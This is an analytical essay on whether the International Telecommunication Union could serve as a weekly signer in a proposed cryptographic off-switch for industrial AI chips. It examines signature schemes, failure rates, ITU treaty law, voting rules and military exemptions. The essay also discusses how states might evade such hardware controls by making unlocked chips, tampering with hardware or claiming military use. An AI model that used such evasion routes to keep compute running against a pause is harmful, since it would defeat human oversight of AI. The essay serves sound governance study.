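# The International Telecommunication Union as a holder of authorization keys for AI chips

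## The weekly signature proposal and what it asks of a signer

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Twenty states founded it in Paris in 1865 as the International Telegraph Union, to make their telegraph networks work together. It now has 194 member states and is based in Geneva. Its highest body is the Plenipotentiary Conference, where all members meet every four years, and which met in Doha in 2026. Between conferences, a Council of 48 member states governs the ITU, and an elected Secretary-General runs the secretariat. The Radio Regulations, a binding treaty, govern how members use radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and the twelve elected members of the Radio Regulations Board rule on disputes under the treaty.

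Some proposals for slowing artificial intelligence in an emergency would require several international bodies to approve the continued operation of industrial AI chips every week. Without those approvals, the chips, which are specialized processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, would stop working. No known proposal names the ITU as one of these bodies, but it is a natural candidate to consider because it is a civilian, technical organization with nearly universal membership. Whether it could fill this role depends on what a signer would have to do.

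### Buterin's proposal

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed the weekly scheme in *d/acc*, an essay on how to make technology safer without concentrating power. He would rather make the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for the harm it causes, and would turn to hardware controls only if convinced that the world needed something more "muscular".

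The aim is to be able to impose a soft pause, cutting the world's available AI computing power by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. For Buterin, that moment would come when AI close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) starts to do things that risk catastrophe. He argues that a year of work with wartime urgency could then be worth a hundred years of complacency.

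Under Buterin's proposal, manufacturers would build a trusted chip into industrial-scale AI hardware but not into consumer devices. Once a week, three "major international bodies", at least one of them without military ties, would each sign an authorization. The chip would let the hardware run for another week only if it found all three signatures. The signatures would be the same for every device, so anyone who authorized one machine would in practice authorize all of them. Buterin suggests that the chip could also require cryptographic proof that the signers had published their signatures on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed.

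The all-or-nothing property is meant to prevent military exemptions. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and he expects governments to exempt their own militaries from any ordinary safety law. Each week, a signer can only approve all devices or none, so it cannot grant an exemption, bargain, punish one company or reward one country.

Buterin concedes that the scheme is a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop about five years later. He doesn't name a body that should sign. The omission is awkward because, in the same essay, he cites the World Health Organization's failure for years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air as an example of what goes wrong when a central authority decides for everyone. His views do not seem to have changed much since. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls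 for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* reported in December 2026 that he still favors cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight.

### Keys and signatures

A digital signature uses a pair of numbers, called keys, that a computer generates together. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message, the signer's computer combines it with the private key to produce a short string, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact message and came from the holder of the private key. If someone alters even one character of the message, the check fails.

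A chip needs to hold only the public keys, so an owner who cuts it open finds no secret to steal. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) designed a detailed circuit for checking signatures, with the public keys wired permanently into the silicon so that no one can misconfigure them later. This also ties the hardware to its signers for life. If governments stopped trusting the ITU after the chips had shipped, they would have to replace the chips or transfer the ITU's private key to a successor.

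The chips stop by default when their permission expires, because their owner controls what information reaches them and could block an order to stop. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a design study for tamper-resistant AI hardware, expiring permission is therefore the only reliable remote off-switch. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the handle a train driver has to keep holding.

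In Petrie's design, unlike Buterin's, thousands of small security blocks on each chip generate random numbers, and the signer has to sign each number separately. This prevents an owner from reusing an old license, but it also lets the signer choose which chips run. A million chips with a thousand blocks each, renewed twice a day, would need two billion signatures daily, whereas Buterin's signer makes 52 a year. Because Buterin's chips share a common signature, they need another way to reject stale authorizations. Presumably each message would carry a week number and each chip a tamper-resistant clock, though Buterin does not go into this.

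### What the 3-of-3 rule implies

If no new signature arrives, the chips stop when their current authorization runs out. They cannot detect why the signature is missing. The ITU might have decided to pause the world's AI, its members might be deadlocked, its signing machine might have broken, or police might have sealed the building.

Under the 3-of-3 rule, the chips run only if all three signers sign, so any one signer can stop them. A government that captured the ITU could halt every chip in the scheme by keeping the ITU from signing. It could not keep the chips running through a pause that another signer had called, because it would lack that signer's signature. A thief who copied the ITU's private key would gain little, since the copy is useless without the other two signatures and does not stop the ITU from signing. But someone who destroyed every copy of the key would disable the chips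 for good. To guard against this, Petrie proposes encrypted backups in several parts of the world, strict control of the premises, and hardware security modules, which are sealed devices that sign internally and never release the key. Every backup gives a thief another target, but under this rule too many copies are probably better than too few.

Accidents are the larger worry. Suppose each signer independently misses one week in a thousand, or about one week every nineteen years, a level of reliability few institutions achieve. Three signers make 156 signatures a year, and the chance that all of them arrive is 0.999 to the power of 156, or about 0.855. The world's industrial AI would therefore have about a 14 percent chance of halting by accident within a year, compared with 5 percent with a single signer. Over ten years, the chance with three signers rises to 79 percent.

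A 2-of-3 rule, by contrast, needs only two of the three signatures, so it fails only if two signers miss the same week, which happens about three times in a million weeks.

| Rule | Signers needed to keep chips running | Signers needed to stop them | Chance of an accidental halt within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signer | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 0.016% |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 14% |

The gap between the last two rows depends on the assumption that the signers fail independently. If a cyberattack or diplomatic crisis always stopped all of them from signing at once, both rules would give the same 5 percent.

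Under the 2-of-3 rule, however, two captured signers could keep the chips running through an emergency, and a single alarmed body could no longer call a pause alone. Buterin gives no reason for requiring all three signatures, but the requirement fits his purpose of making a pause easy to start and hard to evade. For the yearly risk of an accidental halt to fall to 1 percent under the 3-of-3 rule, each signer could miss only about one week in 15,500, or roughly one week in three centuries.

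Longer authorizations would help with some failures. Petrie recommends making them valid long enough to restore a broken connection by other routes, including satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. If signers still signed weekly but each signature lasted two weeks, a halt would require the same signer to miss twice in a row, and the risk would fall to about the 2-of-3 level. This would help much less with a political deadlock than with broken machines, because members who cannot agree one week will probably not agree the next. Each extra week of validity can also delay a deliberate pause by a week, at a time when the delay may matter a great deal.

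### How ready the hardware is

Nobody has built the whole system. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari graded hardware off-switches and remote disablement "requires R&D", meaning that the engineering is plausible but there is no working prototype. Multiparty control, in which several parties must sign before a large training run can begin, was graded "speculative". Ansari's open questions about it include how to manage the keys, who selects the signers, and what happens when a signer does not respond. Most of this is an institutional problem more than a hardware one, since a chip that can check one signature can check three.

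Ansari cites an earlier estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough of the world's hardware carried them. If work began in April 2026, the date of the paper, a working switch would be in place between late 2031 and 2034. The idea is practicable only because chip manufacturing is now concentrated in a few companies, and Ansari warns that this opportunity is shrinking over a similar period.

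Cruder versions could arrive sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility of adding operating licenses to existing chips through firmware, the low-level software that starts a device. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organization RAND in which a chip with an expired license falls back to 1 percent of its performance instead of stopping, which would match the largest reduction in Buterin's range. But owners could decline to install new firmware, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper concludes that someone first has to find and inspect the existing chips.

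### The institutions in other proposals

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk that advanced AI could kill everyone, drafted a complete treaty that gives no role to an existing UN agency. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A new Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a Director-General whom the Council appoints and can recall, and either country could veto its decisions. The Director-General could tighten certain limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval. The draft relies on inspectors and monitored data centers rather than a weekly signature, but a signer would need the same arrangement of one official who can act within hours and a political body that has to confirm the action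 afterwards.

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation for delaying superintelligence until 2040, would also leave the power to halt AI chips with China and the United States. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), a defense of the plan on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the chips in data centers would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either country halt them at any time. This is Buterin's rule with two parties instead of three, since the chips can run only if both consent. A footnote adds that the technology may not be ready in time and that cruder kill switches may be needed until then.

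Other authors use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) pairs a similar agency with a Secure Chips Agreement among states, and discusses chips that would need a continuing signed certificate from a counterparty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" and takes the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate as models. Petrie leaves the choice of signer open and mentions national regulators or the parties to an international agreement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* would accept licenses from any one of a set of governments, a majority of them, or all of them.

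The ITU appears in this literature, but in a milder role. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) maps existing organizations onto the functions that AI governance might need. It lists the ITU with the OECD and the G7, two groups of mostly rich countries, as a body that builds consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI. It lists no existing institution for monitoring compliance, and only export controls on semiconductors for controlling the inputs to AI. Its models for an organization that would set and possibly police safety standards are the IAEA, the UN's civil aviation agency and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering.

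So the usual choice is either the states that control the chips or an agency built around inspection, and the ITU is neither. This is weak evidence against the ITU, since none of these papers seems to consider it for the task and reject it.

### Six tests for a signer

A signer needs legal authority from its members both to sign and to refuse. An official who withheld a signature without that authority would be shutting down a large industry on personal judgment.

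The ITU would need a way to decide quickly, since a week is very short for an organization whose highest body meets every four years. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan explains in detail how each country could cripple the other's computing power but barely explains how they would settle a dispute before doing so. Radar can detect missiles in the air, but the evidence that an AI is dangerous would more likely be the divided opinion of a panel of experts. A co-author of Plan A replied that even a loose arrangement is better than none, and that governments would have to muddle through case by case. That may be good enough for two governments that hold a switch in reserve, but it would work poorly for a body that has to produce a signature every seven days, because missing the deadline has the same effect as deciding to stop the chips.

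Independence matters more than usual under the 3-of-3 rule, since anyone who wants a halt will target the weakest of the three signers. Their motive may have nothing to do with safety. The same critique describes a hypothetical country that triggers a shutdown to gain an advantage over a rival that depends more on AI chips. Each signer also has to be independent of the other two, or one crisis could stop all three from signing.

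The proposal also needs the acceptance of the states that hold the chips, because no manufacturer will install the switch without it. Ansari regards winning that acceptance as the main obstacle to remote disablement and expects many states to reject any concentrated power to turn their hardware off. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in July that more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies had called for an international framework able to slow frontier development. Governments, however, were moving in the opposite direction. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that by September President Trump had rejected a slowdown on the ground that America must stay ahead of China, while Xi Jinping was promoting a China-led open-source AI network to developing countries.

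The signer has little technical work to do but must do it very reliably. It has to guard a key for as long as the chips last, keep backups that nobody can destroy all at once, and never miss a week. The ITU publishes X.509, the standard behind most digital certificates on the internet, but running a signing service is different work from writing a standard.

The last test is whether the signer has a record of being obeyed, which matters because the hardware has limits. Petrie's design is mainly meant to stop a secret private project with about a billion dollars to spend. A national government with physical access to the chips, and perhaps a role in making them, would be harder to stop, and a pause of one or two years would give it time to tamper with them. The switch may restrain such a government only as long as the government chooses to respect it. How states have treated the ITU's decisions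 when compliance went against their interests is therefore evidence about whether its refusal to sign would work.

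## How ITU law and voting would handle a weekly signature

The ITU's powers come from two treaties, which a state must accept together. The Constitution, in force since 1994, sets out the ITU's purposes, its governing bodies and its members' rights, and the Convention adds the working detail. The Radio Regulations and the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs), a treaty on international telecommunication services, also bind members. If the texts conflict, the Constitution prevails over the Convention, and the Convention over the regulations. Any plan for the ITU to authorize computing therefore has to fit the Constitution first.

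### Whether computing counts as telecommunication

Every purpose in Article 1 concerns telecommunication. The ITU exists to extend cooperation among its members, help developing countries build networks, allocate radio frequencies, register satellite orbits and promote common standards. It may also make regulations, but only on "telecommunication matters".

Anyone trying to stretch the ITU's mandate to cover AI chips would probably start with safety, since one of its listed tasks is to promote measures that protect human life. But the ITU is supposed to do that "through the cooperation of telecommunication services", which fits distress calls at sea much better than a halt to data centers.

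The definition of telecommunication is more promising, but the obligations in the Constitution are narrower than the definition. The definition covers any transmission, emission or reception of signs, signals, writing, images, sounds or "intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio, light or another electromagnetic system. Read literally, it includes the signals that thousands of chips constantly exchange over wires and optical fibers when a company trains a large model, but it also includes the signals in a pocket calculator's wiring. Members have to apply the rules in offices and stations that provide international services or could interfere with another country's radio, and a data center training a model for its owner normally does neither.

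The weekly authorization would be a telecommunication, because someone has to send it to the chips. But the right to carry that message doesn't include the right to decide its contents. The ITU Constitution leaves the power to stop communications with governments. Under Articles 34 and 35, each member state may cut off private communications it considers dangerous and may suspend its international service. The ITU's only role is to pass notice of a suspension to the other members.

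None of this would necessarily stop a determined majority. Under the ITU's *General Rules of Conferences, Assemblies and Meetings of the Union*, a conference settles any question of competence before it votes on the substance, so it could decide that authorizing chips is a telecommunication matter. The Constitution provides for arbitration of disputes between member states, but it creates no court that could strike the decision down. The states with the chips could still refuse to comply, which would be the main practical check on the majority.

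### Amending the Constitution

The cleanest solution would be to add the new task to Article 1. Any ITU member can propose an amendment at least eight months before a Plenipotentiary Conference. Two thirds of the accredited delegations with the right to vote then have to approve it. Abstentions don't count in ordinary ITU votes, but here they have the same effect as votes against.

If all 194 members sent delegations, an amendment would need 130 votes, but attendance is usually lower. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, 179 members attended the Doha conference in November 2026, which would put the threshold at 120 if all of them could vote.

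Ratification is the harder part of amending the ITU Constitution, because an amendment takes effect only among the states that have ratified it. A government that disliked the ITU's new task could decline to ratify the amendment and would not be bound by it. The next ordinary conference that could adopt an amendment is due in 2030, though members can call an extraordinary one sooner if two thirds of them, or 130 governments, agree. The Convention is easier to amend, because a change needs the support of only more than half of the accredited delegations, but that change could not override the Constitution.

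The published Constitution shows no amendment later than 2010. The United States proposed no change to any part of either treaty in its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), submitted in March for the Doha meeting. It cited stability and argued that members could adjust the ITU's policies "more effectively and efficiently" by revising resolutions and decisions. The proposal does not mention AI chips, but it would be odd for the United States to defend the treaties as they stand and then ratify an amendment giving the ITU the power to shut down American data centers.

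### Resolutions, Council decisions and separate treaties

The Plenipotentiary Conference can pass a resolution with a simple majority of the delegations voting for or against. It passed one on AI, Resolution 214, in 2022. It could pass another telling the Secretary-General to create a key, guard it and start signing within months.

A resolution could not oblige any member to put the lock in its chips. The signer it created would have no chips to authorize unless governments or manufacturers accepted the scheme by some other means. A later conference could also reverse the resolution by the same simple majority.

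A Council decision is even weaker. The Council governs the ITU between Plenipotentiary Conferences, but only "within the limits of the powers delegated to it". It could therefore run a signing service that the conference had approved, but it probably could not start one itself.

The most promising route is a separate treaty among the states that make and own AI chips. The treaty could require its parties to install the lock and could specify when the ITU may withhold its signature. The ITU's members would then only need to agree that the ITU will take on the task of signing.

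The ITU has faced a similar request before. In early 2012, a diplomatic conference of forty states adopted the Space Protocol, a treaty on legal claims over satellites and other space equipment. The treaty called for an international registry, and the conference invited the ITU to consider supervising it. In the ITU's account of its history, the Secretary-General's representative expressed interest. But the Council left the decision to a Plenipotentiary Conference, according to an ITU text.

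The process took a long time. Before the 2014 conference, SpaceNews reported that satellite operators, manufacturers, launch companies, insurers and financiers opposed the treaty almost unanimously. According to an ITU report, the Council took the matter up again in 2015, 2016 and 2017 before sending it to the 2018 conference. In 2016 councillors were still anxious not to appear to pre-empt that conference, according to another ITU document.

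Six years after the treaty, the members were still discussing whether to supervise a registry, probably in large part because the treaty was unpopular. But a satellite registry is close to the ITU's existing work, and the AI chip industry would have far more to lose from a weekly signature than satellite companies had from a registry.

### Who could decide each week

About 208 weekly signatures would fall due between one Plenipotentiary Conference and the next. Each conference lasts three weeks, so the members would have to delegate nearly every decision.

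Each ITU member has one vote at the conference, whatever its population, wealth or number of chips, and each of the 48 Council members has one vote in the Council. A state loses its vote if it owes at least two years' dues, so there can be slightly fewer eligible voters than members.

**All members by correspondence.** The ITU can poll its members between conferences, and each has one vote. For polls by telegram, the ITU's *Interpretation of the term “majority” in connection with telegraphic consultations* (1957) requires a majority of all members entitled to vote, so not answering has the same effect as voting no. Polling would be too slow for a weekly signature. When members want to call an extra standards assembly, the ITU gives governments six weeks to reply, and weekly polls on that timetable would leave six votes open at once.

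The ITU Council holds one nine-day ordinary session a year, according to the ITU's *Welcome toolkit for newly appointed councillors* (2023). States should propose agenda items eight weeks ahead and submit papers two weeks ahead, to leave time for translation into six languages. The Council can also take decisions by correspondence or hold an extraordinary session in an emergency. It normally works by consensus, meaning that nobody has a serious objection, and rarely votes. Relying on consensus would be awkward for a weekly signature, because there would seldom be time to persuade an objector.

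**The Secretary-General.** Only delegation to an official could reliably produce a signature every week. The Secretary-General legally represents the ITU and may not take instructions from any government. The Deputy Secretary-General stands in during an absence, which would help avoid missed signatures. But the Secretary-General's existing duties are to coordinate the ITU's work and manage its money and staff, and they include nothing like deciding to stop an industry.

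The Council recently gave the Secretary-General a small power with a similar structure. *ITU Council Holds Extraordinary Session* (2026), an account by the RCC, a regional group of communications authorities that includes Russia and Uzbekistan, describes an August 25 meeting about whether Doha was safe enough for the Plenipotentiary Conference. Most councillors wanted to go ahead. They authorized the Secretary-General to cancel if the conference became unsafe or impossible. The Secretary-General was to coordinate closely with the Council and take account of advice from the UN's security department. If cancelled, the conference would move to Geneva in January.

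A signing mandate could follow this model. The Council would define the danger in advance, name the experts whose advice counts, and let the Secretary-General withhold the signature if the danger appeared. But the venue decision was easier than a signing decision would be. The choice was between two venues, the fallback would have cost about 1.5 million Swiss francs, and everyone could recognize a war, whereas experts may well disagree about whether an AI system is dangerous.

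In the spring, the ITU (2026) announced that its secretariat would assess the situation four months before the conference, or around July 9. The Council met more than six weeks after that date. Councillors were probably not in a hurry, but if a signature had been due every week, six deadlines would have passed before they met.

A panel of experts could also make the decision. The members of the Radio Regulations Board serve as "custodians of an international public trust" and, like the Secretary-General, may not take instructions from governments. They must also stay out of decisions that directly concern their own country's administration. But they work part-time, and the ITU can give them extra duties only on radio frequencies. A signing panel would therefore have to be a new body with similar rules.

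### How many votes it would take to stop the chips

Whether the chips keep running depends heavily on how the members word the standing instruction. Suppose it is "sign only if the Council approves". Under the rules in the ITU's toolkit, a tied vote rejects the proposal, so a 24 to 24 split would mean no signature and the chips would stop. A valid vote also needs two thirds of the Council, or 32 members, to be present, so 17 members could halt the world's industrial AI by staying away.

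If the rule is "sign unless the Council votes to withhold", a tie or a boycott keeps the chips running, and stopping them takes a majority vote to withhold. This rule is much safer against accidents and obstruction, but it weakens the deadman's switch because a deadlocked ITU would keep signing through an emergency. A pause would then depend on the other two signers.

The table assumes this second wording and gives the number of votes needed to withhold a signature. The last column covers the case where only the required minimum attends and half of those present abstain, the most abstentions the rules allow before the chair has to postpone the vote.

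| Who decides | If everyone votes | At the minimum attendance, half abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| All members by correspondence | 98 of 194 | 98, under the 1957 rule |
| Plenipotentiary Conference, with Doha's attendance | 90 of 179 | 23 |
| Council | 25 of 48 | 9 |
| Secretary-General | None | None |

The figures in the last column are extreme cases, and a vote on AI chips would probably draw a higher turnout. Turnout was high in Doha, where members cast 173 votes in the election for secretary-general, so 87 would have been a majority (Pham, 2026, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*).

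But conferences have settled contentious matters with far fewer. A vote during the 2012 treaty talks in Dubai passed by 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions, according to *ITUの会議規則* (津川, 2014), a Japanese guide to the ITU's conference rules. That was a clear win under the rules, with about 40 percent of the members in favor.

A hasty decision would also be hard to undo. Under the General Rules of the ITU, a conference can repeat a plenary vote only if a majority of all the members entitled to vote ask for it, and they generally have to wait at least a full day before asking. It would be easier to put a new question to the conference the following week.

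### What a majority represents

By a rough count from United Nations population estimates, the 98 least populous members together have about 280 million people, or 3.5 percent of humanity. The 25 least populous members of the Council that served until the Doha conference together had about 450 million, or between 5 and 6 percent.

Those coalitions are unlikely to form, since Iceland, Eritrea and Singapore have little reason to vote together. Regional groups are a more realistic way to build a majority. The RCC reported that at the August session Algeria wrote on behalf of the African Group and Sudan on behalf of the Arab Group, both in favor of Doha. The African and Arab states together have about 65 members, nearly three quarters of the 90 votes needed at a conference as well attended as Doha. They have well over a billion people, so a majority built around them would look far more representative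 than the arithmetic minimum.

Computing power is much more concentrated than population. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in the paper's dataset and China about 15 percent. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total and is more than a year old, so the exact shares are uncertain. If they are roughly right, the other 192 members together have about a tenth of the world's AI computing power.

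Most ITU members may have few AI chips, if any. In 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford counted only a little over thirty countries with public cloud data centers equipped for AI, which leaves about 160 members without one. Some of these may have private or government clusters, but a majority of 98 could easily come from states with a negligible share of the hardware they were voting to stop.

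### The military exemption

Article 48 of the ITU Constitution is a problem for a scheme that aims to exempt nobody, because it lets members "retain their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations". Military stations should still help in emergencies and avoid harmful interference, but only "so far as possible".

The article covers only radio, so it would not exempt a military data center as it stands, but it matters as a precedent. Governments wrote this freedom into the ITU's basic law for equipment as ordinary as radios, and they would surely ask for at least as much for AI chips that their armed forces regard as vital.

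Members have also stretched the exemption. By 2019, the Radio Regulations Board had heard complaints about two practices, according to an ITU document. Some governments invoked Article 48 after officials had started checking whether a satellite frequency was really in use, which blocked the inquiry and preserved the governments' rights in the Master Register, the ITU's record of internationally recognized frequency uses. Others invoked it for non-military stations.

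The existing rules had no procedure for such claims, so the 2022 conference in Bucharest agreed on one, as the Romanian news agency Agerpres (2022) reported. The ITU then sent the resulting Resolution 216 to its next radio conference. According to a paper submitted to the Bucharest meeting and published by the ITU, officials could ask for clarification, and apply the normal rules if reliable information showed that a claim didn't qualify. Military stations can claim protection from interference only if their frequencies are in the register, according to the same paper.

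The ITU has some leverage over armed forces because they want this protection. It would have none over exempt chips, because a military data center whose chips had no lock would need nothing from the ITU. A government could then move civilian training runs into that data center. Civilian and military AI data centers use much the same hardware, so a false claim of military use would be hard to disprove.

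Buterin's common signature prevents exemptions only among chips that have the lock. Governments could still exempt their armed forces by ordering chips made without it. The treaty that sets up the scheme would have to forbid this, and a signer could do nothing about such chips afterwards.

The ITU would probably meet Buterin's condition that at least one signer have no military ties. It is a civilian organization with no forces or defense mandate, and its purposes include "facilitating peaceful relations." However, its register includes military frequencies, and governments may choose delegates from their defense ministries. Like any other UN agency, it also answers to governments with armies.

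### For and against equal votes

The best argument for one state, one vote is that a disaster caused by AI could harm every country, while only a few own the machines that might cause it. If only those few could shut the machines down, other countries would have to trust them to do so even when their own companies and armies were using them. States with few chips have less to lose from a pause and may find it easier to call one. Under the 3-of-3 rule, a signer that answers to these states would be a useful check, especially if the great powers controlled the other two signers.

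A pause would also harm those states, though at the ITU they would at least have had a vote. Their hospitals, banks and software companies use AI that runs in data centers abroad, and they would lose access to it too.

If votes were weighted by computing power, the United States, with about 75 percent of the total, could decide every question alone. A separate treaty could require a majority of both states and computing power, but this would give the United States a veto over a pause, which China would be unlikely to accept.

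The argument against equal votes is that they have worked at the ITU partly because outvoted members can refuse the result. A revision of the Radio Regulations or the ITRs binds only the members that consent to it, so a majority can write the rules without forcing them on a powerful minority. A member that signs a revision and then says nothing for three years counts as having consented, but members can attach reservations or decline to sign. Withholding the weekly signature, however, would stop everyone's chips at once, including those of the states that voted against withholding it.

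An outvoted government could leave the ITU, but withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, or 52 signatures later. Its chips would still need the ITU's signature after that, so the government would have to replace them, break the lock or put pressure on the people who hold the private key.

This makes the threat to leave weak once the locked chips are in place, but the United States and China would foresee that before agreeing. They would be giving 98 other governments, voting together, the power to shut off their chips, with no lawful way out for a year and no technical way out until they had replaced the hardware. They might accept this if a treaty set narrow, fixed grounds for withholding the signature, but they seem unlikely to accept it for an open-ended weekly vote.

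## The 2026 dispute over the ITU's AI mandate

The ITU's members adopted three resolutions on AI in telecommunications between 2022 and 2025, and governments submitted six proposals to change the first of them in Doha. The United States wanted to stop the ITU from supporting AI governance at all. Its position matters more than its single vote among 194 members, because a weekly signature would be of little use unless the country with most of the chips took part.

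### What Resolution 214 allows

The basic text is the ITU's *Resolution 214*, which the Plenipotentiary Conference adopted in Bucharest in 2022. Members gave the ITU two tasks, both "within its mandate and core competencies". The first is to continue its work on AI related to telecommunications, including studies, training and information exchange on how AI can make networks more efficient. The second is to foster the telecommunication networks and services needed to deploy AI.

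The rest of the resolution is mostly about coordination. The Secretary-General has to work with other UN agencies on uses of AI that help poorer countries develop, share advice about AI in telecommunications, and report to the Council every year. Nothing in it lets the ITU authorize, inspect or forbid anything. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear, and the nearest equivalent is "opportunities and challenges".

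A supporter of the weekly signature could argue that the second task already covers signing, since nobody can deploy AI on chips that have stopped. But a Secretary-General who relied on Resolution 214 would have no good ground for ever refusing to sign, because refusing would halt the deployment that the ITU is supposed to support.

The United States helped write this text. It submitted Canada and the United States' *Draft New Resolution [CAN/USA-1]* (2022) three weeks before the Bucharest conference, and the adopted resolution has almost the same title. The other main source was CEPT's *Draft New Resolution [EUR-2]* (2022), from the regional group of European postal and telecommunications authorities.

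The European draft was more explicit about limits. It described many of the social, economic and ethical issues around AI as "outside the mandate of the ITU" and noted that other institutions were dealing with them. It also treated AI regulation as a matter for national governments. Neither statement is in the adopted resolution, which has only the general restriction to the ITU's mandate and competencies. During the negotiations, members were wary of duplicating earlier work and wanted to keep the subject tied to telecommunications and sustainable development, according to Access Partnership's *The ITU’s Plenipotentiary Conference 2022* (2022).

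### The 2024 and 2025 resolutions

Global Partners Digital, a digital rights organization that attended the conference, expected the resolution to have little effect at first. In *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* (2022), it predicted new guidance documents and toolkits but no change to the mandate. It also expected the ITU's specialized conferences to pass their own AI resolutions, and warned that some members might later try to widen the scope, as they had with the internet of things (everyday devices connected to a network).

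The specialized conferences did pass their own resolutions. The ITU's standardization assembly, which directs the study groups that write its technical standards, adopted *Resolution 101* (2024) in New Delhi. Under the resolution, study groups are to keep developing standards for applying AI to telecommunications, for example in network management, energy use, reliability and security, and to update them as the technology changes.

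Some Asian members had apparently wanted more emphasis on safety. *New Res (AI)*, a proposal from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity that was probably meant for the same assembly, called for standards "to ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness" in telecommunications. A Chinese delegate led the work on it, with help from India, Malaysia and Iran. The resolution that the assembly adopted does not mention safety, and it mentions trustworthiness only in the preamble. Even the Asia-Pacific proposal's title covered only AI in telecommunications, so the proposal would not have applied to a data center that trains a large model.

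The development conference, which sets priorities for the ITU's help to poorer countries, followed in Baku in 2025. Representatives of 160 member states took part, according to the *WTDC 25 Provisional Final Report* (2025) by the Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU). CTU's *WTDC Alignment for the Americas* (2025) lists the new Resolution 91 as "Artificial intelligence technologies in telecommunication development".

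Egypt proposed Resolution 91 and had to address concerns from several regional groups and countries before the conference agreed to it, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. The resolution commits the ITU's development arm to technical assistance and training. MEA Tech Watch calls it a "binding recommendation", but it directs the ITU's work and does not bind governments.

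### How far the work has spread

The ITU does much more on AI than a strict reader of Resolution 214 might expect. The Secretary-General counted over 100 AI activities, including the AI for Good summits, in the ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which was sent to the Council in March. The ITU also had more than 470 AI standards and related publications in print or in preparation. Many of these involve ordinary telecommunications engineering, such as predicting the quality of phone calls or spreading traffic across a network. Others are less related to telecommunications, such as a standard on robots and other "embodied" AI and a project that offers farming advice in Lesotho.

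Some of the work is about governance. In October 2025 the ITU began a training course, "AI governance in practice", in which participants study ethics, cybersecurity and law and draft five-year governance plans. The first edition had participants from 33 countries. The ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, also lead a working group on AI that includes more than 60 UN bodies and has produced a set of ethical principles and a white paper on governance.

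The ITU also belongs to the joint secretariat of two bodies that the UN General Assembly created: a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other interested groups. The secretariat organizes meetings and consultations and has no power to regulate.

A government that wanted the ITU to keep to telecommunications could fairly object to some of this work. The farming project is easy to defend, because Resolution 214 requires the Secretary-General to help other UN agencies use AI for development. The governance course is harder to justify as AI "in support of" telecommunications. The Secretary-General answers that the work is based on several ITU and UN resolutions taken together, and the General Assembly's decisions do separately support the secretariat role.

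The ITU's members have supervised this work lightly. The Council was formally required only to note the March report. That much oversight is probably enough for training courses and technical standards, but a Secretary-General who held an authorization key would need instructions from the Council.

### The American proposal

Governments submitted 287 documents to the Doha conference. Six of them proposed changes to Resolution 214, according to *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, which Anthony Rutkowski of Netmagic Associates published in CircleID a week before the conference opened. The United States submitted one of the six alone, after partnering with Canada in 2022.

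The American text would have made three changes, as CircleID summarizes it:

- "Super intelligence" would replace "artificial intelligence" throughout the resolution.
- References to concerns that members share about the technology would disappear.
- The ITU could no longer do work that supports the governance, regulation or ethics of AI.

President Trump announced the new name in a speech to the General Assembly on September 22, saying that the technology would from then on be "officially called super intelligence". The next day, ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026) reported that the State Department was ordering diplomats in its international organizations bureau to use the term in all communications.

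The change would have made the resolution confusing. The United States evidently used "superintelligence" to mean AI of every kind, but most people who work on AI safety use it in Buterin's narrower sense. They would have read the resolution as a mandate for the ITU to use superintelligence to make telephone networks more efficient. The 2024 and 2025 resolutions would still have used the old name, so the ITU would have had two terms for the same subject.

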